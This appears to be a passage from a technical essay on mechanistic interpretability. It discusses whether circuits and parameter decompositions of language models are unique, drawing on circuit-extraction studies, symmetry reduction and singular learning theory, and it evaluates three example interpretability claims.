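Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) develop this reply for language models in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models always had to continue a repeated sequence of tokens, and the researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits contained different connections, but connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

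They conclude that the search samples from a class of interchangeable circuits. As a control, they trained small transformers to use two different rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer. The same tests told the two apart, which shows that they can detect distinct mechanisms. But the tests treat each attention head or feedforward layer as a unit and cannot show which algorithm runs inside it. The reply therefore answers the argument based on the number of circuits, but largely does not address the one based on the 45,543 interpretations.

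Explanations based on individual neurons can also have alternatives. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested three pretrained models on two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Copying the activations of 12 selected neurons from the first-step question into the two-step question usually made the model prefer the first-step answer ("Simba") to the final answer ("Scar"). Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question. The full group changed the preferred answer on 10, 10 and 8 questions in the three models. On 3, 7 and 7 of these, respectively, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too.

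Such alternatives were more common when the model's confidence in its answer was low (13 of 15 cases) than when it was high (4 of 13), though Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* also finds language-model circuits that perform well but barely overlap, and argues that superposition makes this likely.

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post in a series on choosing between circuits, suggests turning to the parameters after tests on activations failed to single out one set of connections. Parameters add a constraint, because the parts must sum to the weights, but the repeated decompositions and the copying example show that this constraint alone does not guarantee a unique answer.

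### How much uniqueness to demand

One position is that an explanation need only be unique up to symmetry. In physics, adding a constant to the electric potential everywhere changes nothing measurable, and physicists don't treat the two descriptions as rival theories. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) takes gauge theory as a model for removing arbitrary coordinates from transformers. It describes attention by the query-key and value-output products instead of the separate matrices. The best argument for this approach is that the architecture's formula gives the same output for any separate matrices with the same products, so no experiment could show which matrices are the right ones.

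They do not claim that transformers have gauge symmetries in the physics sense, and they note that normalisation and position encoding reduce the symmetry. The larger gap is that invariants cannot distinguish between two divisions of the same weights, or remove the ambiguity from weight changes that preserve the network's outputs only on the data.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* takes the broader view that evidence identifies a class of explanations that the available interactions cannot tell apart. It gives the example of two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Similarly, the input (3, −1) distinguishes the two networks that agree whenever their inputs share a sign. No such test distinguishes the two decompositions of the copying layer, because each correctly predicts the effect of removing its own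 parts. An analyst can still prefer one decomposition for a purpose, such as editing the first coordinate without changing the second.

Bushnaq and colleagues allow that there may be "an entire space of optimal parameter components" that are all faithful. They argue that networks learn well partly because so many good solutions exist, and they value faithfulness above agreement between seeds. But their argument is about how many weight settings solve a task, whereas the repeated runs divided a single setting, so it also needs the premise that one setting has many equally good divisions. The copying layer has equally good divisions only because its inputs are balanced. If (1, 1) and (1, −1) became rare, the coordinate parts would be the better division. Exact ties may therefore be unusual on natural data, although near-ties could be enough for two training runs to reach different answers.

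Singular learning theorists object to dismissing free directions as clutter. The earlier network with loss w₁²w₂² computes the zero function at both (0, 0) and (1, 0), but the Hessian has two free directions at (0, 0) and one at (1, 0). The free directions therefore provide information about how the network produces its output that the function alone does not.

Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, develop this idea for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. They let each entry of a program be misread with some probability, which turns the separate programs into points of a continuous space. For entry i and input x, let gᵢ(x) be the number of ways in which misreading that entry once spoils the output. The curvature of their loss-like function H is then

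½ ∂²H/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = average over x of gᵢ(x) gⱼ(x).

This is a matrix of dot products, like the Hessian of the behavioural loss. To this order, a direction is free when the effects of its errors cancel on every input.

The worked example is a program that checks whether a string contains the letter A, run for two steps on six short strings. The Hessian has 30 directions, of which only four are curved. Of the 26 flat directions, 24 each involve a single kind of error that has no effect, and the other two each combine errors whose effects cancel. One of these two combines rejecting where the program should accept with staying put where it should move right. Both errors produce a wrong result only on the string BA, and the second does so in twice as many ways. This direction links two entries of the program to the same step of the computation. But no actual noisy program lies along it, because that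 would require a negative error probability.

Murfet and Troiani conclude that Bayesian learning can favour one algorithm over another even if both compute the same function. They concede that the geometry depends on the machine that runs the program. If a machine recognised part of the program and looked up the answer instead of running that part, the geometry would not reflect the structure of the skipped part. They offer the extension to neural networks as a hypothesis. Even if the hypothesis is correct, the copying layer has the same geometry however an analyst divides it, so the geometry can constrain an explanation but not determine its parts.

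### Three claims judged

An analyst of the 67-million-parameter language model cannot conclude that a feedforward neuron mainly reads coordinate 17 of the residual stream just because its largest incoming weight comes from there. Rotating the stream changes the individual weights without changing the function. For example, a 45-degree rotation can turn incoming weights of (5, 0) into two weights of size about 3.5. The model ties its embedding and unembedding, so they must be stored separately for this to work. The rotation preserves the length of the incoming vector, 5, which is meaningful because GELU does not allow rescaling.

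The analyst could instead fold in the normalisation gains and then report the cosine between the incoming vector and the direction that an earlier head writes to. The analyst would then test whether the data determine that direction, since linearly dependent inputs would allow others. The single weight also does not identify a part of the network, because a decomposition can split a weight of 5 into 8 and −3. The weight is still useful as evidence about training if coordinate 17 is one of the outliers that Adam appears to produce.

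A second claim is that a head copies the tokens it attends to, because the table W_E W_V W_O W_U has its largest entries on the diagonal. W_E and W_U are the embedding and unembedding, so each entry measures how much attending to one token raises the score of another. Changes of coordinates inside the head and rotations of the stream leave this table unchanged, so the claim passes the first step. Under the rank and distinctness conditions described earlier, the attention layer's function also determines each head's product W_V W_O.

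The data may not single out one explanation. For example, if two attention heads attend to the same tokens in every text in the data, the analyst can't tell which head does the copying and should attribute it to the pair. Texts on which the heads attend to different tokens would allow the analyst to tell which one is responsible.

The analyst should also confirm the effect by replacing the head's output with its output on other texts, not just with zero. Yavuz found 12 neurons whose removal cut a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, but replacing their activations with those from other questions changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal and showed no sign of carrying information about the particular city. If the head passes this test, the claim holds only for its direct effect on the output, because earlier layers may change its input and later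 layers may use its output in other ways.

The third claim is that the roughly 205 subcomponents marked as needed at a position in a text are the mechanism behind the model's prediction there. An exact symmetry maps each subcomponent to a counterpart with the same effect, so the claim passes the first step once the analyst has fixed the decomposition. The evidence from the data is weaker, because the marked subcomponents alone do not match the original model's performance, and removing some combinations of the others can ruin the prediction. The low agreement between runs also gives no support for calling these subcomponents the only mechanism.

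The evidence supports the claim that these subcomponents are enough to reproduce most of the model's performance when the others are completely removed. To claim more, the analyst could decompose the network again with several seeds and use each decomposition to predict the effects of the same edits on new text. If the predictions agree and are correct, they do not depend on which decomposition the analyst found, even if the subcomponents differ.
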